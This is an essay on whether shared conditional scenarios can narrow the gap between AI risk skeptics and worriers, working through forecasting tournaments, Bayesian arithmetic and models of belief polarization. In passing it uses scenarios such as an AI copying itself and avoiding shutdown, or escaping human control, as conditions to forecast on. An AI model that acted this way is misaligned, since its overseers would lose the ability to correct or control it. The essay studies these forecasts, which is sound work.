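# Can shared conditional scenarios narrow disagreement between AI risk skeptics and worriers?

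## Who the skeptics and worriers are, and how their beliefs are measured

People who have thought hard about artificial intelligence (AI) differ by a factor of a hundred or more in how likely they think it is to cause a global catastrophe. In April 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 of them how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median skeptic began at 0.1% and the median worrier at 25%.

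One proposal for narrowing the disagreement is to have skeptics and worriers discuss a shared scenario instead of arguing directly about the distant outcome. Both sides assume the same nearer event or described future, such as a decade of rapid AI progress, and say what they would then expect. Their answers can show whether they disagree about what is coming or about what it would lead to. The evidence on whether this also brings them closer together depends heavily on who the two sides are and how researchers turn their beliefs into numbers.

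### The two camps

In this debate, skeptics think an AI-caused existential catastrophe this century is very unlikely, typically giving it less than a 1% chance. Worriers, whom researchers usually call "concerned", put the chance at roughly 10% or more. People whose estimates fall in between belong to neither group.

Nine of the eleven skeptics in the 2023 group were superforecasters. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that won a forecasting competition run by the US intelligence community in the early 2010s. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the team picked out the most accurate 2% of its volunteers each year, named them superforecasters and had them work together. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic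 Predictions* (2015), by Mellers and colleagues, reported that they stayed accurate across hundreds of questions two years in a row, whereas accuracy due to luck alone should have faded. Superforecasters are generalists, and the reason to take their forecasts seriously is their record of accuracy.

The worriers were all domain experts, chosen for their knowledge of AI or its risks rather than their forecasting skill. Some were AI safety researchers, and others were generalist researchers who knew the field. Two of the skeptics were also domain experts, and several worriers had strong public forecasting records on short-range questions, so the dispute was not simply between forecasters and experts.

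Recruitment also affected the size of the gap. The institute invited skeptics who had put AI-caused extinction below 1% in a tournament it ran in 2022, and worriers it expected to put the risk above 10%. It began its search for worriers with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. The two medians therefore describe two hand-picked groups of eleven and are weak evidence of how opinion divides among experts or forecasters in general. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, acknowledged in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the project had accentuated the disagreement seen in 2022.

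The labels are also misleading because skeptics in this sense don't necessarily think AI is safe. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one of them wrote. Another objected to calling only the other side "risk-concerned". A third argued that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying calls for the same policy response as a 25% chance. Some participants' opening forecasts also fell outside their own camp's definition, with skeptics going as high as 3% and worriers as low as 4%.

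### The wording of the question

Forecasters use "operationalization" to mean the exact wording and resolution rule that make a vague question scorable. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) notes in an essay on long-range forecasting that loose phrasing can make it impossible to say afterwards whether a prediction came true. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, use a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. "Will Iran become a nuclear power?" fails because a country can have a bomb and not admit it. They instead asked whether a country would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons, backed by at least one verifiable test explosion.

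The 2023 project defined existential catastrophe with similar care. Either humanity goes extinct, or it suffers an "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse means that one of two conditions begins before 2100 and then holds without a break for at least a million years:

- the world economy produces less than $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars, about a hundredth of its actual size in 2022; or
- the human population stays below one million.

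This is a very high bar. A disaster that killed seven billion people would not count if the survivors rebuilt within a few centuries, so someone who forecasts 0.1% may still expect terrible things from AI. The rule also complicates scoring, because the only answer anyone could record in 2100 is "no". A collapse would take a million years to confirm, and extinction would leave nobody to confirm it.

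### Medians and very small probabilities

The median is the middle answer when a group's forecasts are put in order, which for eleven people is the sixth. One extreme forecast can shift the mean much more than the median. The skeptics' opening answers ranged from 0.0000001% to 3%, and their mean was 0.54%, more than five times their median. The one person at 3% accounts for half of that mean. If that person had said 30%, the mean would have risen to about 3% and the median would not have changed. The choice between mean and median matters less for the worriers, whose answers ranged from 4% to 65%, with a mean of 28.4%.

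A median hides the spread within a group. The skeptics' highest and lowest estimates differed by a factor of thirty million, while the two groups' medians differed by a factor of 250.

Small probabilities also call for a different way of measuring change. Rosenberg and colleagues think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than a move from 15% to 18%, even though it looks much smaller, and partly for that reason they score changes of mind on a logarithmic scale. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, new evidence multiplies a person's odds by a ratio: how likely the evidence would be if the catastrophe were coming, divided by how likely it would be otherwise. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the odds, from 999 to 1 against to 499 to 1 against, so it takes evidence that is twice as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Going from 15% to 18%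 raises the odds by only about a quarter, which much weaker evidence would justify. A skeptic at 0.1% would have to double their odds a little more than eight times to reach 25%, and a move to 0.2% is the first doubling.

Percentage points are still the right measure for some purposes. A government deciding what to spend on prevention cares about expected harm, and three points of extinction risk carry thirty times the expected harm of a tenth of a point. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) therefore proposes ranking policies by the absolute amount of risk they remove. Whether a group "barely moved" depends on the scale used.

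People may not express such small probabilities accurately. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains." If the median skeptic had written 1% instead of 0.1%, the gap between the camps would have shrunk from 250-fold to 25-fold, though it would hardly have changed in percentage points. People also tend to underestimate how fast risk accumulates over long periods. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, but a forecaster who carelessly averages the yearly figures will still say 1%.

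### Forecasts that assume something

A conditional forecast, written P(U|C), is the probability a person gives to an event U, assuming that another event C has happened. In the 2023 project, U was the "ultimate question" of whether AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, and C was some event that might happen sooner. C is a crux for a person if learning whether it happened would change their forecast of U.

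A person's conditional forecasts have to fit together with their overall forecast:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who gives existential catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks it 35% likely that by 2030 AI will show behavior aimed at copying itself and avoiding shutdown, and she would raise her forecast of catastrophe to 28% if it did. To be consistent, her forecast if it did not must be about 15.7%. Participants in the real project also gave a forecast of catastrophe if C happens, and the researchers calculated the forecast if C does not happen.

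The word "if" in a conditional question can be read in two ways. A participant might estimate how the event itself would change the risk, with everything else held fixed, or might also consider what the event's occurrence would suggest about the world. For example, if the US government passed a set of AI regulations, the rules themselves might lower the risk, but their passage might also mean that AI had become alarming enough to force legislators to act. A forecaster could therefore think the rules helpful and still give a higher chance of catastrophe if they pass. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most of their participants took the second reading, so we cannot infer from the conditional forecasts whether a participant thought an event would be good or bad in itself.

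### Three ways of putting the two sides together

An adversarial collaboration is a joint study by people who disagree, conducted under rules they agree on in advance, to find what would resolve or explain their dispute. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman named the method and wrote the first version of its best-known protocol. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, applied it to a dispute over why people judge "bank teller and active feminist" to be more likely than "bank teller" alone, which is logically impossible. Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig took opposing sides, with Mellers as arbiter. Under their protocol, each side names results that would change its mind and says beforehand how it would interpret unwelcome ones. The arbiter records these predictions so that nobody can misremember them, and controls the data. Each side may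 propose one more experiment after seeing the first results.

The method predates its name. Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had published a similar collaboration on goal-setting in 1988, and the three authors apologized to them in an *Erratum* (2001). Tetlock and the psychologist Cory Clark later took up the approach at the University of Pennsylvania, where a standing project now promotes it.

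The founders of adversarial collaboration did not promise agreement. In the lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman said, "People don't change their minds." Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman still disagreed at the end of their collaboration, and argued that a collaboration succeeds if it produces surprising results, insightful discussion and new hypotheses to test.

A persuasion tournament is a forecasting contest that rewards participants for improving other people's forecasts as well as for their own accuracy. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock set out the design in March 2022, and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks later that year. Under the proposed scoring, the writer of an explanation earns the amount by which it reduces a reader's error, which is the squared distance between the reader's forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it does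 not). For example, if an explanation moves a reader from 40% to 60% and the event occurs, the error falls from 0.36 to 0.16 and the writer earns 0.20. If the explanation had moved the reader down to 20%, the writer would have lost 0.28.

That score can't be calculated until the outcome is known, which will take decades for questions about 2100. The designers propose "reciprocal scoring" for these questions, in which teams of accurate forecasters try to predict the median forecast of another such team. The organizers can check these predictions within days, but the results show only how well the teams understand each other's judgment, not who is right about the outcome.

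Structured expert elicitation has the longest history of the three. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to pool expert judgment on military questions. Experts make estimates privately, see the group's estimates and reasons without names attached, and estimate again, often over several rounds. Anonymity keeps a senior or forceful member from dominating. Some later versions, such as the IDEA protocol, add open discussion between two private rounds. These methods usually aim to improve the group's estimate. They do not require experts to work out why they disagree, which is the purpose of an adversarial collaboration.

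### How far ahead forecasting skill reaches

All three exercises are limited because most of the evidence that anyone forecasts well comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. In one comparison of superforecasters with other participants, which Rosenberg and colleagues cite, the average question stayed open for 214 days, whereas a question asked in 2023 about the year 2100 stays open for 77 years.

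Tetlock and colleagues tested longer-range forecasts that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders, and accuracy declined the further ahead they forecast. This is some evidence that long-range forecasting isn't hopeless, but the researchers deliberately chose slow-moving variables with a history to learn from, to give forecasters "a sporting chance". They also list small samples and rushed participants among the study's weaknesses. An AI-caused existential catastrophe has no past cases to learn from, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, accept that even skilled forecasters may have limited ability to anticipate rare or unprecedented events.

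Even less is known about the accuracy of conditional forecasts, because little research has tested it and a forecast can't be scored if the event it assumes never happens. So neither camp can settle the argument by citing its credentials. Superforecasters earned their records on much shorter-term questions, and experts' knowledge of AI doesn't prove they can predict where it will lead. If the two sides' forecasts move closer together, that shows they have influenced each other or responded to the same evidence, but both could still be wrong.

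## What agreeing on a scenario can do to a disagreement

People who favor shared scenarios hope that a skeptic's and a worrier's forecasts of catastrophe will move closer together when both assume the same future. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, two groups might disagree about how long it will take AI to write code that improves itself, but agree that humanity would be in serious danger once it could. Their forecasts should match when both assume that AI has reached that point.

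The argument has five premises:

1. Both sides mean the same thing by the scenario.
2. They disagree mainly about how likely the scenario is.
3. They would give about the same forecast of catastrophe if it happened.
4. They would change their forecasts in the way they say they would.
5. Their dispute is about facts, and not about values or what counts as good evidence.

Skeptics' and worriers' conditional forecasts alone can't show whether both sides have the same scenario in mind, or whether either would react to it as predicted. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Joe Carlsmith (2023) imagines someone who says they would put the chance of doom at 20% if GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, turned out to be "scary smart". When they meet the model, it frightens them far more than they expected, and they jump to 50%. Suppose they had agreed in advance that, if GPT-6 was that smart, they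 would sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe. They expected the ticket to be worth $20 to them, but now they have to sell it for $30 when they value it at $50.

### Splitting a gap into two parts

A consistent person's overall forecast of U is the average of their forecasts with and without a scenario S, weighted by how likely they think S is. Two people can therefore reach different forecasts of U by disagreeing about how likely S is, or by disagreeing about what would follow if it did or didn't happen. The difference between their forecasts is exactly the sum of two parts:

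- The likelihood gap is the sum, over all scenarios, of (difference in scenario probability × average conditional forecast).
- The within-scenario gap is the sum, over all scenarios, of (average scenario probability × difference in conditional forecast).

Here the only scenarios are S and not S, but the same formula works for a longer list, such as slow, moderate and rapid progress, as long as exactly one of them must happen. The formula accounts for the whole gap, which can be checked one scenario at a time. Suppose the worrier gives a scenario probability a, and gives catastrophe probability c if that scenario happens, while the skeptic gives b and d. The scenario then contributes ac − bd to the gap, which equals (a − b)(c + d)/2 + (a + b)(c − d)/2.

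The table shows three invented pairs of people with almost the same gap.

| Source of the gap | Person | Chance of S | Catastrophe if S happens | Catastrophe if not | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Worrier | 80% | 30% | 1% | 24.2% |
| Likelihood | Skeptic | 5% | 30% | 1% | 2.45% |
| Within the scenario | Worrier | 50% | 48% | 1% | 24.5% |
| Within the scenario | Skeptic | 50% | 4% | 1% | 2.5% |
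| Both | Worrier | 60% | 40% | 1% | 24.4% |
| Both | Skeptic | 20% | 10% | 1% | 2.8% |

The likelihood pair's overall forecasts differ by 21.75 percentage points. Both forecast 30% if S happens and 1% if it doesn't, so the within-scenario gap is zero and their disagreement disappears if both assume S. Their probabilities for S differ by 75 points, which adds 0.75 × 30%, or 22.5 points, to the overall gap. Their probabilities for "not S" differ by 75 points in the other direction, which subtracts 0.75 × 1%, or 0.75 points.

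The within-scenario pair differ by 22 points overall. Both give S a 50% probability, so their likelihood gap is zero and the whole difference comes from their forecasts within S, which are 44 points apart and count for half of the overall forecast. Assuming S therefore doubles their disagreement from 22 points to 44. Someone who saw only the overall forecasts could not tell that assuming S would bring one pair together and move the other further apart.

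Most real pairs probably resemble the mixed pair, whose 21.6-point disagreement consists of a 9.6-point likelihood gap and a 12-point within-scenario gap. If the skeptic adopted the worrier's 60% for S, the skeptic's forecast would rise by only 3.6 points, because this skeptic doesn't think S is very dangerous. If the worrier adopted the skeptic's 20%, the worrier's forecast would fall by 15.6 points. Both figures are reasonable measures of how much their disagreement about S matters, so the formula uses averages, which give the midpoint, 9.6. Convincing a skeptic that AI will advance quickly may therefore change the skeptic's forecast very little, even when convincing a worrier that it will advance slowly would change the worrier's forecast a lot.

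The split also depends on the choice of scenario. If S were a coin toss, the two people would agree on its likelihood, and the whole gap would be about the risk given each result. If S were the catastrophe itself, both would say 100% if it happens and 0% if it doesn't, so they would differ only on how likely S is. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, an essay on using such forecasts to compare people's views, therefore rules out conditions that overlap with the outcome. The two sides would disagree widely about the likelihood of a scenario called "AI escapes human control for good", but this would reveal very little, because the scenario assumes most of what they are arguing about.

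### How low forecasts limit the method

The likelihood pair's forecasts differ by a factor of ten. The two camps' opening medians in 2023, 25% and 0.1%, differed by a factor of 250. Disagreement about the likelihood of S alone can produce a gap that large only if the skeptic thinks S is extremely improbable. The probability that S and catastrophe both happen, P(S) × P(U|S), can't exceed the overall probability of catastrophe, P(U). Suppose a worrier at 25% gives S an 80% chance and thinks catastrophe is possible only if S happens. The worrier's probability of catastrophe given S is then about 31%. A skeptic at 0.1% who agrees with that 31% can't give S more than about a 0.3% chance.

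Rosenberg and colleagues use a similarly extreme pair to illustrate a question whose answer would bring two people's estimates closer together. Alice puts the chance of AI-caused extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both say 90% if AI causes "transformative" economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it doesn't. Their overall estimates differ so much only because Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%.

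The same rule keeps a skeptic's conditional forecast low for any scenario they take seriously. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and the chance of rapid AI progress at 10% can't put the chance of catastrophe given rapid progress above 1%. A worrier's conditional forecast will usually be many times higher, which means much of their disagreement must be about what would happen if the scenario occurred.

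The same arithmetic can show that a forecaster doesn't believe their own forecast. Carlsmith once published a 5% estimate of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070, along with a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by then. Dividing the first by the second gives a risk of about 8% if the systems are built. Carlsmith realized he would be much more frightened than an 8% risk implied if he were facing such machines, and concluded that 5% had been too low.

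### What each side can expect

A consistent person's forecast today equals the average of the forecasts they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. If that average were higher than today's forecast, they would already have a reason to raise it. They can still predict which way their forecast will probably move. Carlsmith's example is someone who gives an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and puts the chance of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their forecast today is 42%. They will probably raise it by 8 points, but there is a one-in-five chance that they will lower it by 32, so the expected change is zero.

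Each side can therefore expect that, on average, only the other will move. In the likelihood pair, both people know they will agree once they learn whether S has happened. The skeptic thinks there is a 95% chance that S won't happen and both will end up at 1%, and so expects the worrier to come down by an average of 21.75 points. The worrier thinks S will probably happen, bringing both to 30%, and so expects the skeptic to go up by the same average amount.

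The within-scenario pair agree about the chance of S, so each expects both of their estimates to stay the same on average. Their disagreement will double if S happens and disappear if it doesn't.

A second limit applies to large changes. As Rosenberg and colleagues point out, someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, see more than a 10% chance that it will ever exceed 1%. If that chance were greater than 10%, those futures alone would bring the average of their possible future forecasts above 0.1%, even if the forecast fell to zero in all the others. In general, nobody can see more than a 1/x chance of their forecast rising x-fold. The median skeptic of 2023 could therefore see at most a 0.4% chance of ever reaching the median worrier's 25%.

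Worriers are under the same rule, and Carlsmith applies it to people who are nearly certain of doom: someone at 99.99% can give at most a 1% chance to ever falling to 99%. But a worrier at 25% already thinks catastrophe probably won't happen, so they can consistently give up to a 76% chance to dropping to 1% or lower. When skeptics in a study hardly move, they may be doing just what their opening forecasts implied, so the lack of movement isn't by itself a sign of stubbornness. Rosenberg and colleagues list this limit among the reasons questions about the years before 2030 explained so little of the disagreement they studied.

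These limits apply to what people can expect, and real changes can exceed them. A skeptic who saw a 5% chance of becoming much more worried may in fact become much more worried. Another may decide that the original number was a mistake. In that case, Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and adopting the better number instead of defending the old one for the sake of consistency.

### Why the two sides can know each other's views and still disagree

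A theorem in Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) seems to imply that two rational people who have heard each other out should end up agreeing. Aumann proved that if two people have the same priors, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. A prior is the probability someone gives an event before seeing the evidence in question. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end.

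An example adapted from Aumann shows how opinions alone can carry information. Someone randomly draws one of four tickets, numbered 1 to 4. Ann learns whether the number is below 3. Ben learns only whether it is 4. Both want to know the chance that it is 1 or 4.

Suppose the ticket is 1. Ann knows it is 1 or 2, so she says one half. Ben knows it is 1, 2 or 3, so he says one third. From his answer, Ann learns that the ticket isn't 4. If she had known it was 3 or 4, she would now know it was 3 and drop to zero. When she repeats "one half", Ben realizes that the ticket must be 1 or 2, and he moves to one half. They now agree without having shown each other any evidence. In a passage quoted in Econlib (2015), the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson describe a person's opinion as a powerful summary of everything that person knows.

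Ann and Ben succeed because they agreed from the start that all four tickets were equally likely. Skeptics and worriers have no such shared starting point, so common priors is the condition of the theorem that most plainly fails here. The participants in the 2023 collaboration spent two months reading each other's forecasts and reasons and still disagreed widely. Rosenberg and colleagues found that skeptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while worriers started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Both sides know about the slow changes and the extinctions, so exchanging more information won't remove the difference.

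A lasting disagreement doesn't by itself show that the two sides have different priors. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (Lederman 2014) identifies four assumptions in Aumann's proof besides the common prior, and shows that relaxing any one of them allows people with the same prior to go on disagreeing. One is that it is common knowledge between the two people that each revises beliefs by Bayes' rule. That can easily fail in an argument about AI, where each side may suspect the other of bias. One skeptic in the 2023 project complained that worriers spend too much time in silos without ideological diversity, working through doom scenarios based on theory. Someone who believes that will discount a worrier's estimate of 25%, even if the two of them started with the same prior.

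Philosophers and economists also dispute whether rational people may have different priors. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson observes that disagreement is easy to justify if priors may differ and very hard otherwise. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists readily accept that people have their own preferences but not their own probabilities. According to Lederman, Morris also argues that the common prior assumption can't be right, because apparently rational people disagree in public all the time. Lederman replies that such disagreements don't refute common priors, since Aumann's other assumptions could be at fault. If Hanson is right, at least one side in the AI debate is unreasonable, but he offers no way to tell which, and a shared scenario would not correct an unreasonable prior.

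### How the same evidence can drive people apart

Agreeing on exactly what a piece of evidence means may not bring two people closer, because Bayes' rule multiplies both people's odds by the same ratio. Suppose both sides consider an alarming discovery four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The discovery moves a skeptic from 0.1% to about 0.4% and a worrier from 25% to about 57%. The gap between them grows from about 25 percentage points to nearly 57, although the ratio of their probabilities falls from 250 to about 143. The worrier's odds remain 333 times the skeptic's.

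This is why two people can agree on a forecast within a scenario without agreeing on how strong a piece of evidence the scenario would be. When the likelihood pair learn that S has happened, both move to 30%. The odds rise by a factor of about 1.3 for the worrier, who expected S, and by a factor of 17 for the skeptic. They reach the same forecast only because the skeptic treats S as much stronger evidence than the worrier does.

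Two people's beliefs can also move in opposite directions without either person making a mistake. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) describes two spectators who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while the other thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is. They agree about chess and about the position on the board, but they draw opposite conclusions because they have different background beliefs about who is playing which color.

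Jern and colleagues work out when the same evidence can move two people's beliefs in opposite directions. If the evidence depends only on whether the hypothesis is true, and both people agree on how, their beliefs must move in the same direction. If the evidence also depends on something else, and they have different beliefs about that, their beliefs may move in opposite directions, which can bring them together or drive them apart. So if an event could make skeptics more worried and worriers less worried, similar events could do the reverse.

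Jern and colleagues apply this to a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study that found it deterred crime and another that found it didn't. Both groups became more convinced of their original views, which psychologists took as a clear case of irrational bias. Jern and colleagues show that this response could have been rational. If participants believed that most experts disagreed with them and that researchers tend to find what they already believe, they could dismiss the unwelcome study as biased and give more weight to the welcome one because it went against what most experts believed. Jern and colleagues' experiment suggested that people tend to revise their beliefs in the directions this analysis predicts, but they don't establish that the 1979 participants reasoned this way.

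The 2023 project contains a similar case about AI. One worrier said that a year of economic growth above 15% would lower their forecast of catastrophe to perhaps 25%, because it would mean that humanity had built superhuman AI and survived at least a year of it. A skeptic saw little connection between growth and catastrophe, but supposed that such growth might mean AI had become very influential without adequate controls. The worrier already expected powerful AI and would learn from humanity's survival, while the skeptic would learn mainly that powerful AI had arrived.

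People can even diverge on several questions at once. In *Bayesian Polarization*, Danenberg (2025) considers two people with opposite leanings on economic and immigration policy. The more liberal one gives a 3/8 chance that the liberal policy is best on both issues, 1/8 that the conservative policy is best on both, and 1/4 to each of the two mixed answers. The more conservative one reverses the 3/8 and 1/8. They then learn that the mixed answers are wrong, which favors neither side. On each issue, the liberal's confidence in the liberal policy rises from 5/8 to 3/4, while the conservative's confidence in it falls from 3/8 to 1/4.

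The same numbers would fit two people, one who doubts and one who expects both that AI will soon far surpass humans and that it will escape human control. If they learned only that either both things will happen or neither will, they would move further apart on each question. If a catastrophe requires both, each person's forecast of catastrophe would double, from 1/8 to 1/4 for the doubter and from 3/8 to 3/4 for the other. They would move in the same direction on the question that matters most, but the gap between them would widen from 25 to 50 percentage points.

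More evidence doesn't necessarily resolve this. Earlier theorems had shown that people who are certain how to interpret the evidence eventually converge. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz examined what happens when people aren't certain in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (2006). According to Danenberg, their later work showed that even slight uncertainty about interpretation can leave substantial disagreement after endless evidence. *Change My View?* (2026) summarizes models by Freeborn in which people can split into opposing groups purely because they began with different worldviews, even though they agree about how reliable the shared evidence is and how their beliefs depend on one another.

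None of this proves that skeptics and worriers are reasoning well. Bias and group loyalty could produce the same pattern, and the models show only that the pattern alone doesn't prove anyone is reasoning badly.

### Finding a disagreement without reducing it

Narrowing a gap means bringing two people's forecasts of U closer together, while locating it means finding which of their beliefs produce it. Assuming a scenario can locate a gap immediately, but doesn't narrow it. The likelihood pair give identical answers when they assume S, but their forecasts of U stay at 24.2% and 2.45% because neither has learned anything about whether S will happen. The exercise does give them a better question to argue about, which is whether AI will progress rapidly within a decade. They can investigate that now and check the answer fairly soon, unlike an outcome in 2100.

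Locating a disagreement also helps people choose what to study. The pair who disagree about the scenario's likelihood would benefit from research on the pace of AI progress. That research would be nearly useless to the pair who disagree about what would happen within the scenario, because they already agree about the pace. They need evidence on whether people could control the resulting systems. Rosenberg and colleagues measure both how much the answer to a question would inform one person and how much it would reduce the disagreement between two. Researchers have also divided the variance in a whole group of economists' forecasts into similar parts, separating disagreement about likelihood from disagreement within scenarios.

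Knowing where they disagree can be enough for two people to agree on what to do. The likelihood pair both think S would bring a 30% risk, so they could agree today on emergency measures to take if it happens, even though one of them expects never to need them. The within-scenario pair can't agree on measures this way, because one would be responding to a 48% risk and the other to a 4% risk. They could still agree on how urgent it is to find out which of them is right.

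The exercise can also help someone working alone. Molly describes an expert who first puts some outcome at 10%. The expert then considers a related event, estimates how likely it is and how likely the outcome would be with and without it, and finds that these estimates imply 13%. Other people can then examine the reasons for the new figure.

If two people still disagree after assuming a scenario, they can assume a further event within it. For example, they might both assume that AI progress is rapid and that developers lose control of a powerful system, and then see whether they still disagree. This works less well if they group questions differently. In Molly's example, one person sees two questions as nearly the same, because both depend on how competent institutions are, and another treats them as separate problems. A list of scenarios that makes sense to one may leave out what matters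 to the other, so Molly suggests having each person forecast on the other's questions as well as their own.

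## Whether exchanging arguments moved anyone

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice had AI risk skeptics and worriers exchange arguments, and neither exercise brought the two sides close to agreement. In 2022, 169 people debated dozens of questions about global risks. In 2023, 22 people with sharply opposed views on AI spent two months on that subject alone. Several of the people who changed their forecasts in 2023 gave reasons that had little to do with what their opponents told them.

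### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialized in AI and the rest in nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or long-run risks in general. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meetup. Effective altruism is a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, and it has long treated AI as a leading threat. The experts' forecasts are therefore a poor guide to what AI researchers in general think.

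Participants forecast in four stages. They first worked alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. In the final stage, each team could read another team's forecasts and reasoning before its members gave their final answers. The organizers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 of the 59 questions.

Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, so most of the money went to arguments and to other kinds of predictions. Scott Alexander explains in his review of the results, *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), that participants could earn it by persuading others or by forecasting nearer events well, such as a small pandemic or a limited nuclear exchange. They could also earn it by predicting other people's answers, under the reciprocal scoring that Karger and colleagues had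 proposed that March.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the median forecasts for AI:

| Outcome by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe (more than 10% of people die within five years) | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI extinction (fewer than 5,000 people survive) | 3% | 0.38% |

In 2022, the AI experts' estimate was nearly six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and eight times for extinction. The 250-fold gap in 2023 was much larger because the institute sought out people at the two extremes. The typical AI expert in 2022 put the risk of extinction at 3%, which would have been too low to qualify as a worrier in 2023.

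The two groups had four months and a financial incentive to share their best arguments, but Karger and colleagues report in their 2025 paper on the tournament that neither side materially moved the other's views. Alexander points out that the two groups' answers were close wherever history was a clear guide, as it is for global warming or for how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency. They differed on events with no precedent, including global nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI.

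Karger and colleagues think this would be puzzling if the participants had methodically weighed evidence by Bayes' rule. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when no result could soon embarrass them. As support, they cite findings that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be.

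Extreme long-range forecasts are weak evidence of bias, because an unbiased person who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable than it was in 2022 would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The overestimates are harder to explain without bias, since participants had an incentive to guess accurately. They suggest that some of the most worried people hadn't noticed how unconvinced their colleagues were.

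### Why critics thought the tournament was a poor test

Some participants and readers blamed the format for the lack of movement. Damien Laird, who took part, later wrote that engagement within teams declined over the months, with "fewer comments being made and chat messages being sent". About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The order of the stages made this worse, because the two groups didn't start talking to each other until the third stage, when many people were already tired.

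Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most of the others, thought 59 questions spread efforts to persuade too thinly. In an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he says he would rather have concentrated on when AI would become dangerous if nobody had aligned it with human aims, and how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and felt he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with.

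McCluskey had one success, with a participant who found it very mysterious how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. He pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about causes, and the person began to think the problem might be solvable. However, McCluskey suspected that the same person had other doubts of this kind that never came up. He made no headway with the many superforecasters who saw recent AI progress as more hype. He admits he was unprepared to argue the point because he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people held that view.

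McCluskey may have been unlucky in his teammates. He saw only a small fraction of the participants, and Rosenberg and colleagues say the experts included well-published AI researchers from top laboratories. But if he went through the whole tournament without noticing a machine learning specialist, other superforecasters may never have heard the case for AI risk from anyone who knew the technology well.

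Alexander agreed that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before, and thought a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other topics, was too little time to absorb them. He still concluded that the disagreement was real. He didn't think the prizes had distorted the answers, and he thought the sensible forecasts on pandemics and climate showed that the participants weren't incompetent. He also doubted that the result could be dismissed because ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out after the tournament. In his view, they mainly made powerful AI seem closer, and most participants already expected human-level AI by 2100.

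After the tournament, Alexander lowered his estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction from 33% to somewhere between 20% and 25%. He did so simply because so many capable forecasters disagreed with him. He thought their arguments, as McCluskey reported them, were bad ones he had heard before, and they made him less willing to defer.

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 near-term questions that resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reported no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

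### The 2023 follow-up

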